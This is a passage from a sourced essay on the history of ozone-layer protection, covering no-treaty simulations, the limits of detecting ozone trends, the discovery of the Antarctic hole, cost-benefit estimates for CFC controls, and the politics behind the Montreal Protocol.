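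The American stalemate also does not account for the whole difference. The scenario begins three years before the US spray ban and covers all countries, and much of its benefit presumably comes from restricting sprays in Europe and elsewhere, which the EPA had no power to do. If the EPA had turned its 1980 notice into a rule and other governments had not followed, the rule would have lowered peak chlorine by much less than 20 percent.

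### If there had been no treaty

Accounts of the ozone story often include much larger numbers, which come from simulations of a world that never controlled CFCs. Willi and colleagues cite three such studies, led by Michael Prather in 1996, Olaf Morgenstern in 2008 and Paul Newman in 2009, in which emissions of ozone-depleting gases keep growing as they had before the Protocol. In all three, the ozone layer is badly depleted over the whole globe by the middle of this century. According to the 2013 review, up to two-thirds of all ozone could have been lost by 2065.

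That is far from the 2 to 4 percent that the National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1984. Surface chemistry explains some of the gap, but the assumption about growth is crucial. The Academy assumed constant emissions. If emissions instead grew by 3 percent a year, the highest rate modelers considered in 1985, they would increase more than tenfold in 80 years.

The human consequences are less certain than the ozone loss. The EPA later estimated that the full Protocol and the amendments that strengthened it would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million deaths from the disease among Americans by 2165. The 2013 review also mentions a potential loss of half the world's agricultural production. Such a round figure warrants caution, because the review also cites evidence that stronger UV-B cut the yield of one soybean variety by 19 to 25 percent but had no effect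 on another.

These simulations are good evidence that the world needed to control CFCs at some point, but poor evidence about when, because they compare acting with never acting. Nobody who favored waiting in 1980 had proposed waiting until 2065. The 1975 scenario is more relevant to the effect of the actual delay. Its 20 and 30 percent figures mean that real chlorine peaked about a quarter higher over the middle latitudes, and about two-fifths higher over the poles, than it would have with early substitution.

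The 1987 treaty avoided the worst of the damage because governments kept tightening it. Had they stopped at the original 50 percent cut, chlorine would have kept rising for decades. Instead, they phased out almost 99 percent of the production of ozone-depleting substances, well above the roughly 82 percent that the box model requires.

### The recovery so far

Chlorine and bromine over Antarctica peaked around 2000. By 2025 they had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's announcement *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The total has fallen by less than a third, because the air already held some chlorine and bromine before the hole appeared.

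The size of the hole varies a good deal with the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was much larger. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that it had covered an average of 25 million square kilometers at its height, the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. Scientists attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps cold air over Antarctica. Ozone inside the hole did not fall as low as in the worst years of the early 2000s, and the Secretariat still considers the long-term recovery on track. But 39 years after governments signed the Protocol, a cold and stable Antarctic winter can still produce one of the largest holes on record.

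The WMO and the United Nations Environment Program publish a full assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. Newer dates may already be available. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

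Newer research suggests that the recovery may take longer. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are already slowing it. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting gases used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent of the amount produced would escape. *Repair delayed* (2026), a Down To Earth magazine report on new research, says that feedstock leaks and spacecraft debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade, pushing full restoration toward the 2070s.

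## Whether waiting would have brought proof in time

The slow decay of CFCs would have mattered less if scientists could have detected ozone loss while it was still small. Governments could then have waited for a measured decline before acting, and accepted a modest amount of further damage. Whether this was realistic depended on how small a loss existing instruments could detect, and how soon.

### The smallest detectable loss

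Most ozone records came from Dobson spectrophotometers, ground instruments that compare two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. Readings are in Dobson units, with 100 units equal to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at ground-level pressure. A typical reading is around 300, but ozone varies with the weather, the season, a 28-month cycle in tropical winds and the eleven-year cycle of the sun. NASA's satellite team prepared for readings from 200 to 650 units. By comparison, the NAS expected in 1976 that CFCs would remove about 0.07 percent of the ozone a year.

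In July 1977 NASA brought statisticians and atmospheric scientists to Boulder, Colorado, to discuss how large a change in ozone had to be before they could detect it. Campbell (1981), in *Ozone Trend Detectability*, reported that their answers ranged from 1.5 percent to about 6 percent. At 0.07 percent a year, a loss of 1.5 percent would take about 21 years. A loss of 6 percent was nearly all of the eventual loss of about 7 percent that the NAS then expected, so on the most cautious estimate, the damage would be almost complete before it could be proved.

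The lower figure came from Hill, Sheldon and Tiede (1977), in *Analyzing Worldwide Total Ozone for Trends*, and was the best technical support for the evidence-first view. Using records from nine stations, they calculated that an abnormal fall of 0.26 percent a year would be detectable after six years, when the total loss reached 1.56 percent. If CFCs were responsible, a warning at that point could limit the eventual loss to 2.3 percent. But 0.26 percent a year was almost four times the rate the NAS expected, and a slower decline would take longer to detect. The 2.3 percent limit also depended on governments cutting emissions soon after the warning, without years of argument over the cause.

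The cause of a change in ozone was hard to establish, because a statistical test could detect the change but not explain it. Several people at Boulder pointed out that the pattern of variation in climate records sometimes changes abruptly after years of stability.

In *Trend Analysis of Total Ozone*, an appendix to the 1982 NAS report, the meteorologist Hans Panofsky gave an example from Arosa in Switzerland, where ozone had been measured for almost fifty years. The trend there from 1936 to 1945 was close to zero. From 1940 to 1949 it was a fall of 33 Dobson units, roughly a tenth of the total, when CFC use was far too small to explain it.

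Panofsky reported that statisticians put the standard deviation of a ten-year global trend at about 1 percent, while most meteorologists preferred 2 percent or more. A trend normally has to be about twice its standard deviation to count as significant, so ozone would have had to fall by 2 to 4 percent in a decade. The models predicted a fall of only about 1 percent, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018).

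Panofsky wrote that meteorologists would therefore consider trend analysis "an unreliable early warning system". He estimated about a 5 percent chance that a flat twenty-year record masked a man-made loss of 4 percent or more. Some statisticians took a flat record as good evidence that the effect of CFCs was well below 4 percent, but such a record could not rule out a loss of 1 or 2 percent. Panofsky also warned that, because of the lag, governments that waited for a significant decline might see ozone fall to "intolerable levels".

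In 1981 Rabin had expressed the same worry more precisely, writing that the measurements might come only after total emissions had passed "the threshold of tolerable risk". He did not say where that threshold lay, and someone willing to accept a 5 percent loss had less reason to worry than someone who would accept only 1 percent.

In 1985 the global record still showed no detectable ozone loss. In *Ozone and Temperature Trends*, a chapter of that year's international assessment, Labitzke, Miller and colleagues estimated the trend from 1970 to 1983 at almost exactly zero, plus or minus 1.1 percent per decade. The predicted loss was slightly smaller than that margin, so the result could not rule it out.

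The theory did suggest a better place to look, at an altitude of about 40 kilometers, where ozone varies little and the models predicted much larger percentage losses. The Boulder meeting recommended monitoring that region, and NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried an instrument that could do so. Within a year, however, contaminants had settled on the instrument's optics, and an international panel judged it unsuitable for tracking such small changes. As late as 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel had two estimates of the loss near 40 kilometers since 1979, 3 percent and 9 percent, and a decline in solar activity probably caused some of that loss.

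### Halley Bay

The first unmistakable ozone loss appeared over Antarctica, where the models gave no reason to expect it. The Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* recounts that British scientists had been monitoring ozone there since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The monitoring began long before anyone connected CFCs with ozone.

At Halley Bay, the October ozone average began to fall in the mid-1970s. By 1984 it was about 40 percent below its 1957 level, while other months had changed much less. Andersen and colleagues note that Japanese and British stations recorded a drop of about 20 percent in 1981, but that none of the scientists published the result or checked it with other stations. In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi reported low readings from the Japanese station at Syowa, but few people noticed.

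On October 10, 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, who checked the Halley data for the British Antarctic Survey, wrote to NASA's center at Wallops Island, Virginia, to report ozone values of around 200 Dobson units. He asked whether satellite data could confirm them and whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico might have caused them. But another NASA center, Goddard in Maryland, ran the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone at Wallops passed his questions on.

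The discovery reached a wide audience in May 1985, when Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* in *Nature*. They criticized treating one-dimensional models for 30 degrees north as estimates for the whole globe. The circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so they looked for a chemical cause. They suggested that the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter and early spring made the air there uniquely sensitive to rising chlorine.

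The paper reporting the Antarctic ozone loss established the loss much more firmly than its cause. Andersen and colleagues admire the discovery but say the paper went beyond the evidence in blaming CFCs. Chlorine did turn out to be responsible, and the cold was essential. But the proposed mechanism, a shift in the balance between two nitrogen gases, left out the reactions on ice.

### What NASA's satellite had recorded

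NASA's software flagged very low ozone readings as possible errors but never discarded data, according to Richard McPeters, the head of the agency's ozone processing team. In a reply printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), he wrote that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. He blamed a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview for the popular story that NASA would have found the hole first if its computers had not thrown away the low readings.

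The popular story is partly right. The program calculated total ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, all of which contained at least 200 units. It could not reliably process values much lower than that, so the flagged readings were kept in the archive but left out of the normal results.

Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the satellite data, describe a series of ordinary delays. Computers were slow and processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not see the October 1983 readings until June 1984. It noticed the flagged readings within hours and first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year. It then checked them against readings from the American station at the South Pole, which showed a normal 300 Dobson units because the operators there had measured at the wrong wavelengths, an error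 nobody had yet discovered. Measurements from the British station at Halley Bay could have settled the matter, but the British did not send them to the world archive in Canada.

New South Pole data from October 1984 matched the satellite readings. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

NASA's scientists have an obvious interest in this version, but the date of the conference summary supports it. Joseph Farman was more critical. Readers of Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, quoted an oral history in which he complained that the computer had flagged some 70 percent of one October's data without anyone looking. But even he thought NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985.

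Schmidt, a climate scientist, blames the delay in reporting the ozone hole more on poor communication than on software. He also thinks that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have reported the hole if the British had not. This second point is convincing because NASA had already mailed its summary and the ozone loss was growing too large to miss.

The satellite's main contribution was to show how far the ozone loss extended. At Prague, Pawan Bhartia presented a map on which the loss covered all of Antarctica. Images from the same October day in 1979 and 1983 showed a large decrease there but no visible change nearer the equator, so the discovery did not yet show that ozone was declining over places where many people lived.

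### Three explanations and two expeditions

In late 1985 scientists were still considering three explanations for the hole. Chlorine from CFCs might be destroying the ozone, air low in ozone might be rising from below and pushing ozone-rich air aside, or a peak in solar activity might have produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Each explanation predicted different gases in the hole. Rising air would carry up gases from the lower atmosphere, the solar theory required unusually high levels of nitrogen oxides, and the chlorine theory required large amounts of chlorine monoxide.

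The National Ozone Expedition went to Antarctica in August 1986 with ground instruments and balloons. Its measurements of nitrous oxide, a gas that comes from below, counted against the theory that rising air caused the ozone loss. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987) also reported a direct correlation between seasonal temperature and the conversion of chlorine from its unreactive form. Zurer's *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic* (1988) judged in hindsight that this first expedition had already collected all the key data needed to identify chlorine as the cause. Many skeptics were not convinced.

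A larger expedition changed their minds. In August and September 1987, two NASA research aircraft made 25 flights over Antarctica from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One, the high-altitude ER-2, flew into the ozone hole with instruments that measured ozone and chlorine monoxide at the same time. They recorded about 500 times as much chlorine monoxide as at similar heights over the middle latitudes. Ozone stayed almost unchanged through the dark polar winter. Once the sun returned, it fell within three weeks in the same region where chlorine monoxide was high.

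This result is hard to explain by air movements alone, since they would not make ozone fall so precisely where chlorine monoxide rose. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) put the increase in reactive chlorine at a more cautious 50 to 100 times. By its calculations, the measured chlorine and bromine could account for 60 to 100 percent of the rapid ozone loss that spring. It also treated the solar and air-movement theories as ruled out, although the cold, isolated air over Antarctica had made the chemistry possible.

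NOAA, one of the agencies involved, counts the ER-2 data from September 16, 1987, among the most compelling evidence. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that day, so the negotiators could not have used the data. Two weeks later, The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that a scientist on the expedition was still describing a "complex interplay" of chemistry and air movement. NASA's team thought it was too early to discuss the global implications. In May 1988, when the researchers met in Snowmass, Colorado, Zurer reported that the debate was over.

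Governments therefore agreed to the Protocol without waiting for proof. They had known about a large and alarming ozone loss for two years, but its cause was still in dispute. The 1989 assessment described the treaty's scientific basis as a theoretical prediction that ozone would eventually decline if CFCs kept accumulating.

### Losses over populated latitudes

In 1985, data from the Nimbus-7 satellite seemed to show that ozone was falling by about 1 percent a year worldwide, far faster than the models predicted. In October 1986, NASA and several other agencies formed the Ozone Trends Panel, which eventually involved more than 100 scientists, to check this result and the Antarctic one. The panel found that much of the apparent global decline was an error. A plate that the satellite used to measure incoming sunlight had deteriorated, and earlier analysts had corrected for this wrongly.

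The panel then reexamined the Dobson records, discarding some stations' data and correcting others for changes in the instruments. After allowing for the solar cycle and the tropical winds, it found that average yearly ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986. The panel's chairman, Robert Watson, announced the result on March 15, 1988 (Climate Institute, *Panel Reports Global Ozone Drop*, 1988).

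The table compares the panel's measurements with what models had predicted. The Antarctic prediction comes from the two-dimensional model in the 1985 assessment.

| Region and season | Predicted ozone loss | Measured ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 km up, 1979 to mid-1980s | 5–12% | 3% or 9%, depending on the instrument |
| Middle and high northern latitudes, winter, 1969–86 | 0.8–2% | 2.3–6.2% |
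| Antarctica, spring, by 1987 | At most 3–4% | More than 50% |

The agreement was thus worst in Antarctica, and the measurements were still ambiguous at 40 kilometers, where the theory had told scientists to look.

Some specialists objected to the panel's methods. At Snowmass, Wayne Evans of Canada's atmospheric service called the changes to the Dobson data "politically unacceptable and scientifically unacceptable". Independent researchers later ran five new analyses of the same revised data, which put the average winter loss at 3.2 to 4 percent, a little below the panel's 4.4 percent. This is good evidence that the decline did not depend on one statistical method, but it does not fully answer Evans, because the new analyses used the data he had criticized.

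The panel's result also shows how much judgment a "measured" loss can require. An official who distrusted models and wanted plain measurements would still have had to trust a long chain of corrections. Labitzke and colleagues had used many of the same kinds of records and found no global trend through 1983. Three more years of data can explain only part of the difference, so some of the loss had presumably already happened when the 1985 assessment reported none. Even after finding a loss, the panel said only that CFCs and other gases might have caused the northern decline "wholly, or in part".

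### How much was luck

Supporters of the evidence-first view can reply that proof did arrive. Scientists confirmed the cause of the Antarctic hole about thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the finding for the northern latitudes followed within months, before any catastrophe had occurred. In *Discovering the ozone hole* (Hansen, 2012), Bhartia estimated that the middle latitudes lost about 5 percent of their ozone between 1970 and 1990, enough to raise UV-B by about 5 percent. He did not think anyone could attribute an increase in skin cancer to this change.

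This is a strong reply, and the timing was not all luck. Several countries had ozone stations in Antarctica, and NASA had a satellite overhead, so somebody would almost certainly have noticed the hole by 1986. Governments had also paid for the aircraft, instruments and laboratories that scientists used to find the cause quickly.

But the proof came when it did largely because the models had underestimated the damage. If chlorine had destroyed ozone only through reactions between gases, as the models assumed, there would have been no ozone hole, and the winter loss over the northern latitudes by 1986 would have been 2 percent at most, which scientists would have struggled to separate from natural variation. At 1 percent a decade, a 4 percent loss would take forty years. Officials who trusted the low estimates of the early 1980s could reasonably feel less urgency, but they had little reason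 to expect decisive measurements soon.

The place and timing were also fortunate. The reactions on ice first caused a huge ozone loss over a continent with almost no permanent population, for about two months a year. They began when chlorine was still at no more than about 2 parts per billion. If they had needed 6 parts per billion, the hole would have appeared only after decades more of emissions, and most of the chlorine would have stayed in the air long afterward.

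The Halley Bay record was another piece of luck. NASA's satellites had occasionally measured around 200 Dobson units over Antarctica since 1970, so a single low reading did not seem remarkable. The decline from year to year did stand out, and the British could see it because they had been measuring ozone at the same place since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to CFCs.

Even with this luck, the warning did not keep the damage within the limit Hill and colleagues had hoped for. The eventual global loss was about twice that limit, partly because governments took years to phase out CFCs after scientists detected the decline.

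Rabin's worry was justified in Antarctica, if a recurring ozone hole counts as an intolerable risk. By the time Farman and colleagues published, chlorine had passed the level at which the hole forms. According to the 1989 assessment, chlorine would still be at about 1.9 parts per billion in 2060 even if the world stopped all emissions of the main chlorine and bromine compounds by 2000.

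## What controls cost, and why the stalemate ended

If controls had been cheap, the doubts about models and measurements would have mattered much less, because a government loses little if a cheap precaution turns out to be unnecessary. Replacing CFCs in sprays had saved money. The EPA paid the Rand Corporation for a series of studies to find out what it would cost to restrict the remaining uses.

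### The price of a cap

Rand's 1980 report, which Rabin summarized, covered what regulators could require with existing technology. Some makers of flexible and rigid foam could recover and recycle their CFCs, companies that cleaned parts with CFCs could install better equipment, and certain refrigeration systems could use other chemicals. Rand expected that without controls, American emissions would more than double by 1990.

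Rand also estimated that mandatory standards would cost about twice as much as tradable permits for a similar reduction. If one company can avoid using a pound of CFC for $1 and another for $3, a standard that makes each cut its use by 10 pounds costs $40 in total. If they can trade permits, the first company can make the full 20-pound cut for $20 and sell its spare permits to the second. A regulator could match this result only if it knew every company's costs, which the EPA did not. In *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, a British trade department paper for a United Nations workshop, Ambler (1986) likewise thought that mandating particular technologies was unlikely to be the cheapest approach.

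The freeze the EPA proposed in 1980 looked inexpensive. *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), another Rand study, estimated that holding production at the 1980 level would cost the economy $275 million to $342 million over the decade, depending on how quickly users adapted. Some makers of foam packaging might close, with up to 2,000 layoffs nationwide. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982) reviewed about 100 ways of reducing emissions from uses other than sprays and identified nine that could together cut those emissions by about a third without serious nationwide economic harm.

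These figures make the industry's warnings about hundreds of thousands of jobs look greatly exaggerated, at least as an objection to a freeze. But Palmer and Quinn also explained why companies might fight a rule that cost the country so little. A cap makes CFCs scarce, so users pay more for every pound they still buy. Economists count these extra payments as transfers rather than costs to society, because one group's loss is another's gain. The transfers could be up to twelve times the cost to society, and the businesses that used CFCs and their customers would pay them.

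### The EPA's cost-benefit analysis

The EPA published a draft cost-benefit analysis in December 1987, three months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and a final version in August 1988. In both, the EPA concluded that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs under almost any plausible assumptions. The table gives the EPA's final estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

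| Policy | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 |
| Freeze, then a 20% cut | 3,396 | 12 |
| Freeze, then cuts to 50% | 3,488 | 13 |
| Freeze, then cuts to 80% | 3,553 | 22 |
| 50% cut and a freeze on halons (close to the Protocol) | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same, with an 80% CFC cut in the United States | 3,589 | 24 |
| 50% cut and halon freeze by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |

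The EPA counted costs up to 2075 and health benefits for Americans born before that year. It valued each life saved at $3 million and discounted future benefits and costs by 2 percent a year. It assumed that companies would adopt the alternatives promptly and that most other countries would take part in the international options. It also assumed that, without controls, CFC use would keep growing until 2050.

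Almost all the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths. The strictest option would prevent about 3.7 million of them. Everything else the EPA could price, including cataracts, crops, fish, plastics and flooded ports, came to less than 2 percent of the total.

The comparison of benefits and costs was most sensitive to the discount rate. At 2 percent a year, a benefit of $1 million that arrives in 80 years is worth about $205,000 today. At 6 percent, it is worth about $9,500. The higher rate cut the ratio of benefits to costs for a treaty like the Protocol from about 170 to about 12, counting only the cancer deaths. The costs were also uncertain. Slow adoption could raise the cost of the strictest option to $65 billion, which was still under 2 percent of the benefits.

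By these estimates, a freeze would have delivered 93 percent of the Protocol's benefits for a third of its cost, because most of the predicted damage came from growth in CFC use, which a freeze stops. The estimates therefore support limiting CFCs much more strongly than they support the particular limit that governments chose. They also weaken the argument that acting alone was pointless. A cut by the United States alone would have achieved less than half as much as a treaty, but would still have been worth about 65 times its cost to Americans.

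All of this depends on the models and on a forecast of sales more than sixty years ahead. In August 1988 the EPA still based its case for regulation on calculations from theory. It left the Ozone Trends Panel's measurements out of its final analysis because they had arrived too recently to be fully considered.

### Forecasts and actual costs

The best later check on the cost estimates is *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000), which compares them with market prices after the controls took effect. Those prices indicate the marginal cost, the cost of giving up one more pound. Forecasts from May 1986 were far too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly too low for CFC-113, the electronics solvent. They probably came from *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, 1986), the work of a Rand team that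 included Hammitt. Forecasts from August 1988 appear to have been too low.

That last finding conflicts with a popular account. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) wrote that technological innovation made the Protocol cost even less than the predicted $21 billion. Hammitt's comparison deserves more weight because it uses actual prices, although it covers marginal rather than total cost. The early forecasts were mostly too pessimistic, and forecasters seem to have overcorrected once the treaty existed.

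Governments also went much further than the 50 percent cut the EPA had priced. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) forecast that a complete phase-out would cost about $2 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposed the policy, forecast a cost of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Even the upper figure is less than 3 percent of the benefits the EPA had calculated, so a critic of the phase-out also needed to show that the EPA's benefit estimate was wrong.

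Forecasts of what environmental rules will cost are often too high. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with results for 25 environmental and workplace rules. The forecast cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6. They warned that some rules cost less than expected because the rules achieved less, in which case the benefits were overestimated too. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70 percent of them, companies had complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected.

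DuPont planned to sell electronics companies a new solvent to replace CFC-113. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the companies didn't wait for it. They switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or changed the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

### Why nobody had the substitutes ready

By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Each substitute would have required hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, and nobody would have bought the substitutes while CFCs were legal and cheap.

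This was a sensible business decision, but it created a circular problem for regulators. Companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and the lack of substitutes was one of the main arguments against regulation. Section 157 of the Clean Air Act reinforced the problem by requiring the EPA to consider feasibility. Waiting could produce better evidence about ozone but not about substitutes, because nobody was paying to research them.

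The high price of the substitutes was also less of an obstacle than it seemed. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, but the gas was only a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner, so a buyer would hardly notice the increase. The bigger worry was that existing equipment might become useless if the supply of CFCs ended too soon.

In 1986, when regulation looked likely, the industry conceded that it could have substitutes within about five years. If the EPA had imposed its 1980 freeze, companies might have started developing them several years earlier. But a freeze by the United States alone would have been a weaker incentive because it would have created a smaller market for the new chemicals.

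Even binding limits could give companies a reason to delay. The EPA noticed that if it gave production quotas to existing manufacturers, they would profit from the scarcity and might delay the substitutes that would end it. In the agency's most pessimistic case, a two-year delay would transfer more than $10 billion extra from customers to producers. The EPA suggested adding a fee to remove the incentive, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall.

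### The talks before Vienna

The international talks that began in 1982 had the same trouble with costs, because each side proposed what it had already done. In 1984 the United States joined Canada and the Nordic countries in the Toronto Group, which wanted all countries to ban nonessential CFC sprays. The European Community proposed a limit on production capacity, like the one it had adopted in 1980.

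Each proposal would have cost its sponsors almost nothing, and each had a weakness that opponents could point out. A spray ban would not have restricted other uses of CFCs, and the European limit left room for output to grow.

The negotiators could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no controls. But governments passed a resolution at Vienna to reopen the talks, aiming to sign a protocol in 1987. They did this two months before the British paper on the ozone hole was published, so the hole cannot explain why the negotiations resumed, though it may help explain why they succeeded.

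### What changed in 1986

In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and then DuPont, came out in favor of an international limit on CFCs. In November the State Department set out principles for a treaty with deep cuts. Neither change had looked likely a year earlier.

The ozone hole is the most familiar explanation for the end of the stalemate. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, even though scientists were still arguing about its cause. The hole attracted public attention as a slow decline in ozone never had. In the spring of 1986 David Doniger of the NRDC warned that without immediate cuts the world would face an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer afford to experiment with the atmosphere.

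The Antarctic ozone hole probably mattered more to the public and to ministers than to the people negotiating the treaty. Benedick wrote in his 1991 book *Ozone Diplomacy* that the delegates worked from global models and did not discuss Antarctica. He had a reason to say so, because it makes the treaty look more farsighted. But the models could not reproduce the hole, so delegates could not have used them to calculate a percentage cut in CFCs from it.

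In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson gives more credit to the international scientific assessment. Scientists from many countries completed it in 1985, and the sponsoring agencies published it in 1986. Its estimate of ozone loss under constant emissions was no more alarming than the NAS's in 1982. The assessment was useful because it gave governments a common account of the science and showed how much worse the loss would be if emissions grew. After that, it was harder for a government to dismiss the theory as the work of American scientists.

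Good evidence from inside DuPont supports Parson's explanation. The company had helped build the industry's system for reporting CFC production, and by the mid-1980s the reports showed that growth in other uses had more than offset the decline in sprays. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated the effect of continued growth, using models and assumptions like those in the assessment. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

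DuPont's scientists changed their advice although no one could attribute any observed loss of ozone to CFCs. The new observation in their calculation was that sales were growing again. This does not fit well with the company's later claim that it had acted on hard evidence rather than speculation, though it is consistent with a sincere respect for the models.

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize DuPont's commercial interest. The spray ban had left American manufacturers with too many plants, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices had been flat for more than a decade. The substitutes would be specialty chemicals with high prices and few competitors, and DuPont had the research capacity to lead that market. Only governments could create the market, by restricting the cheaper CFCs. When DuPont changed its position, European producers suspected that it had secretly made a technical breakthrough.

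The evidence for this motive is persuasive, but it does not explain the timing. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had been poor businesses since the late 1970s, and DuPont had known about the expensive substitutes for about as long. If profit had been enough, the company could have welcomed the EPA's proposal in 1980, but it helped organize the opposition. Sunstein suggests that progress on substitutes changed the industry's position, but DuPont had stopped paying for most of that work. It seems more likely that DuPont began to see regulation as an opportunity once it expected to be regulated.

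The NRDC's lawsuit helped create that expectation. The settlement gave the EPA a deadline but no duty to regulate, so it was not much of a threat by itself. But Thomas was more willing to regulate than his predecessors in the early 1980s, and the ozone hole made inaction harder to defend. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted about ten. A treaty with weaker limits that also bound its European competitors was much better for DuPont than a strict law at home.

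Congress added to the pressure with two Senate bills in early 1987. At a hearing that May, John Chafee, one of the sponsors, asked Benedick whether the bills had helped him negotiate a strong treaty, and Benedick said yes (Haas 1992, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, notes). This is modest evidence, because a diplomat would be unlikely to tell a senator that his bill hadn't helped.

The political scientist Peter Haas credits an "epistemic community", his term for a network of scientists and officials in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem. After interviewing more than thirty people, he concluded that members of the network had gathered the evidence, persuaded decision makers and in some cases taken over the channels through which governments made decisions. He thought their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont. McFarland, for example,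 worked for DuPont and was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. But a similar network had existed since the 1970s, and it needed officials who were willing to use its arguments. It achieved little between 1980 and 1985.

Another political scientist, Karen Litfin, argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the same scientific facts could support either side, depending on how people framed them. A predicted ozone loss of a few percent sounded tolerable and was open to disputes about the models. EPA officials increasingly talked instead about chlorine and the 85 percent cut needed to stop it from accumulating, a figure that did not depend on any ozone model. Litfin also thought that the hole, although formally outside the talks, made people take the worst cases more seriously. Her account explains how the theory became much more persuasive even though it had changed little. But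 it is hard to test, because the framing changed at the same time as the assessment, the hole and the head of the EPA.

The explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes imply. The assessment and the return of growth gave officials and companies a reason to worry about the future, and the ozone hole made delay politically risky. DuPont then had to choose between kinds of regulation, and it preferred one it could profit from.

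### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

The American position nearly collapsed in the spring of 1987, when more conservative officials in the Reagan administration attacked it. The EPA wanted strong controls, but the White House budget office was skeptical of them. On May 20 the issue went to the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level group. The council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) lists officials including the president's chief economist, his science adviser and the head of NASA.

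The president's Council of Economic Advisers favored controls. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo written five days before the meeting, Moore (1987) asked colleagues to include the economic benefits in their briefing. Using the EPA's risk estimates, he calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths, assuming people did not change their behavior to avoid the sun.

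The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers, credits the economists' analysis with helping to sway the debate. Sunstein says it resolved the disagreement. Stephen DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) is more cautious, saying that economic arguments played "a significant role". DeCanio worked for the council at the time, so he knew the events well but may have overrated his colleagues' influence. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputed Sunstein's history in a guest post that the Independent Institute, a free-market research group, pointed its readers to.

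The economists' cost-benefit analysis came too late to end the stalemate. The State Department had announced its principles six months before the May meeting, and DuPont had changed its position two months before that. The analysis probably helped the American position survive an attack from within the government, which was important because the Europeans had little reason to accept deep cuts if Washington was about to abandon them.

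### What governments agreed to

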